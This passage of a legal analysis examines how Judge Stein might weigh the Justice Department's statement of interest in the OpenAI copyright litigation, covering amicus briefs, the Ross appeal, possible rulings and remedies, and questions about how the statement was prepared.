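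One loss and one win are too few to measure the government's influence, especially since the parties it supported made many of the same arguments. The reasoning in the two decisions suggests that the justices followed the government only when they found its argument convincing. In *Warhol*, the government urged them to look only at the foundation's licence to a magazine, and the majority did so. In *Google v. Oracle*, the majority rejected the government's view of both the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

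The government has also had some success in copyright appeals in Stein's circuit. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Amicus Briefs Archive* lists several of these cases, including *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998). In that case, the Second Circuit agreed with the government that rival publishers could copy the page numbering of West's law reports, but the case was not about fair use.

The department now relies heavily on *Google v. Oracle* without telling Stein that the government had opposed that result. Under *Skidmore*, this change of position counts only slightly against the department, because the Supreme Court had since changed the law. The department also insists that each use be judged separately, which is consistent with the government's argument in *Warhol*.

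### The motions and the publishers' request

OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each moved for summary judgment on 4 September, three days after the department filed its statement, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The parties blacked out traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal comments in the public versions. OpenAI asked for oral argument in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the book cases and in a memorandum of the same title in the news cases.

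The parties had until 6 November to file their final replies, three weeks later than first planned, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). On 24 November the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) announced that briefing in its case was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing, then rule based on facts both sides had agreed to. By 5 December neither a hearing date nor a ruling was public.

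In their response to the department, the news publishers asked Stein to give the statement "no weight at all". PayAuthors lists their reasons, including that the court must decide fair use for itself on the record. That is correct, but the statement could still deserve some weight, because judges always decide for themselves and read outside arguments to help them do it.

The publishers have a better point when they complain that the department filed before seeing the evidence. That evidence matters for factual questions, such as whether a working market for training licences exists or how often ChatGPT repeats an article. It matters much less for legal questions, because a lawyer can argue without it that competition from dissimilar works is not a harm under section 107. Stein could reasonably consider the department's legal arguments on their merits and give little weight to its predictions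 about how licensing would affect the industry.

The publishers also fault the department for not engaging with the Copyright Office's report. They can fairly argue that the report is more thorough, but not that a view deserves respect simply because it comes from an agency.

### The amicus briefs

Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November, according to Hendrix. Three days earlier, *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs* (Harfield, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, had counted 52. The figures probably differ because Harfield counted the briefs that outside groups filed in the last week of October, while Stein also accepted at least one that seems to have arrived earlier. That brief, by the writer Kevin Kelly, is number 2112 on the court's docket, and the others that Hendrix links to run from 2304 to 2462. The other three may also have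 arrived before or after that week.

Harfield says that most of the briefs support the copyright owners. Her organisation filed one of them, but her claim is plausible. Rijo reports that on 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that supported its side, including the department's statement. Even if OpenAI left out several others, fewer than half of the 56 filings would probably support the defendants.

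Book and news publishers, record companies and Hollywood unions back the plaintiffs, as does a brief joined by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The backers of OpenAI and Microsoft include library associations, technology trade groups, the image-generation company Midjourney and the investment firm Khosla Ventures.

Several filers do not clearly support either side. Hendrix lists Sag as supporting neither party, although OpenAI quoted him in its post. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also supports neither party in its brief, which OpenAI did not mention. The foundation thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

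These private briefs could reduce the statement's influence because some of them address questions the department left open. The Wikimedia Foundation discusses retrieval, while the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argue that training licences are workable. The number of briefs on each side has no legal significance, and Stein may adopt a good argument that only one filer makes.

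### Use of the statement elsewhere

Within days, Ross Intelligence tried to use the statement in its appeal against Thomson Reuters. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States' Statement of Interest* (2026) reproduces the company's letter. Ross sent it under Rule 28(j), which lets a party tell an appeals court about important new authority after filing its briefs. The website predicted that other AI companies would do the same.

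Ross lost its appeal less than four weeks after the letter, despite the department's support. This is only weak evidence about how Stein will treat the statement, since Ross's product was not generative AI. The judges had also heard argument on 11 June, according to the opinion by Montgomery-Reeves, so they may have largely made up their minds before the department filed. But the case shows that a court can reject a developer's fair use defence soon after learning of the government's position.

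OpenAI has also used the statement to make its case to the public. In its October post, it listed the "United States Government" alongside librarians, musicians and law professors who support fair use. This may help OpenAI's reputation, but it should not affect the ruling.

### Three possible rulings

Stein could rely on *Authors Guild v. Google* and the two California decisions to hold that training is fair use, without citing the department. The statement would matter most if he adopted its strict separation of training from outputs. Lowenstein Sandler writes that this approach would "materially narrow" claims about training.

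Such a ruling would not end the litigation. Stein has already let the authors pursue claims over ChatGPT's outputs, according to Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The authors alleged that ChatGPT had generated text with the characters and plots of their books. The parties could also keep fighting over pirated copies, which the department left aside, according to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*.

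If Stein instead holds that training was not fair use, he will probably explain why the department failed to persuade him. He has no duty to, but an appeal would be almost certain, and the appeals judges would see the statement too. He might say that the department overlooked the Second Circuit's decisions on lost licensing fees, or that it separated training too sharply from the product OpenAI was building.

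The statement could then become more useful at the remedy stage. Axios writes that a ruling for the Times could "wreak havoc" on the business models behind the AI industry. A judge in the Second Circuit must consider whether ordering a company to stop infringing would harm the public interest. The department's claims about national security and competition bear directly on that question, though they are only loosely connected to the four fair use factors. Stein could reject everything the department says about fair use and still cite the statement as a reason not to order OpenAI to withdraw its models. The public interest would give him much less reason to reduce damages, because Congress set their range by statute.

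The judge might also let OpenAI appeal before a final judgment, as the trial judge did for Ross. A judge can do this when there is substantial room for disagreement about a controlling legal question. The conflict between the department and the Copyright Office would be some evidence of such disagreement, though conflicting court decisions would be stronger.

Stein could instead find a real dispute about important facts and send it to trial. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court said that a jury may settle factual disputes, such as those about market harm, but that the judge decides whether the facts amount to fair use. The department's statement would be of little use to a jury. It contains legal argument and no testimony, and a judge would be unlikely to let OpenAI's lawyers show jurors a government brief endorsing their client's position. The publishers could even quote the department's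 closing remark that fair use "hinges on the specific facts" to argue for a trial.

A decision to hold a trial might not last. In September 2023 Judge Bibas ruled that a jury should decide fair use in the Ross case. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content* says that he postponed the trial two days before its start and invited new motions. In February 2025 he decided the question himself and ruled against Ross. The agreed facts in the Authors Guild's case also make a trial less likely there than in the news cases. Stein could combine these outcomes, for example by approving training and sending retrieval to trial.

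### Whether a flawed process would matter in court

Even if the House Democrats obtained proof that the department had consulted neither office, Stein would have little reason to strike the statement. No statute required consultation, and the federal rule on striking improper material covers pleadings, such as complaints and answers, not statements of interest. He could strike it under his general power over his docket, but judges normally presume that government officials have done their jobs properly. The lack of consultation would be relevant under *Skidmore* because it suggests that the department was less thorough, but Stein can see what the department left out by reading the statement.

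Proof that OpenAI had written part of the statement would be more serious. On appeal, most outside groups must disclose whether a party's lawyers wrote any of their amicus brief, so that judges know whether it is independent. The rule exempts the federal government and does not apply in Stein's court, but he could share the concern behind it and treat those passages as additional argument from OpenAI. He could also ask the department for an explanation.

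OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes a recent dispute in the same litigation. It says that the plaintiffs' lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded an important study they cited, and that the court granted OpenAI's motion about the study and the plaintiffs withdrew it. A judge cannot easily repeat a study, so he needs to know who paid for it. Such disclosure matters less for a legal argument, because he can check the argument by reading the cases.

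Bias would weaken the department's policy claims more than its reading of precedent. Stein can decide for himself whether *Authors Guild v. Google* supports separating training from outputs. But the department offers little evidence for its warnings about licence fees, so he has to rely partly on its judgement. If OpenAI or Microsoft had supplied those warnings, he would have good reason to discount them.

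Stein is unlikely to have such proof when he rules. The lawmakers wrote to Blanche, not to the court, and a request for government records can take years. If the evidence emerged after a ruling for OpenAI, the publishers could raise it with the Second Circuit. But appeals judges decide for themselves whether undisputed facts amount to fair use, and Stein was free to ignore the brief, so they would care more about whether his legal reasoning was right than about who had helped write it.
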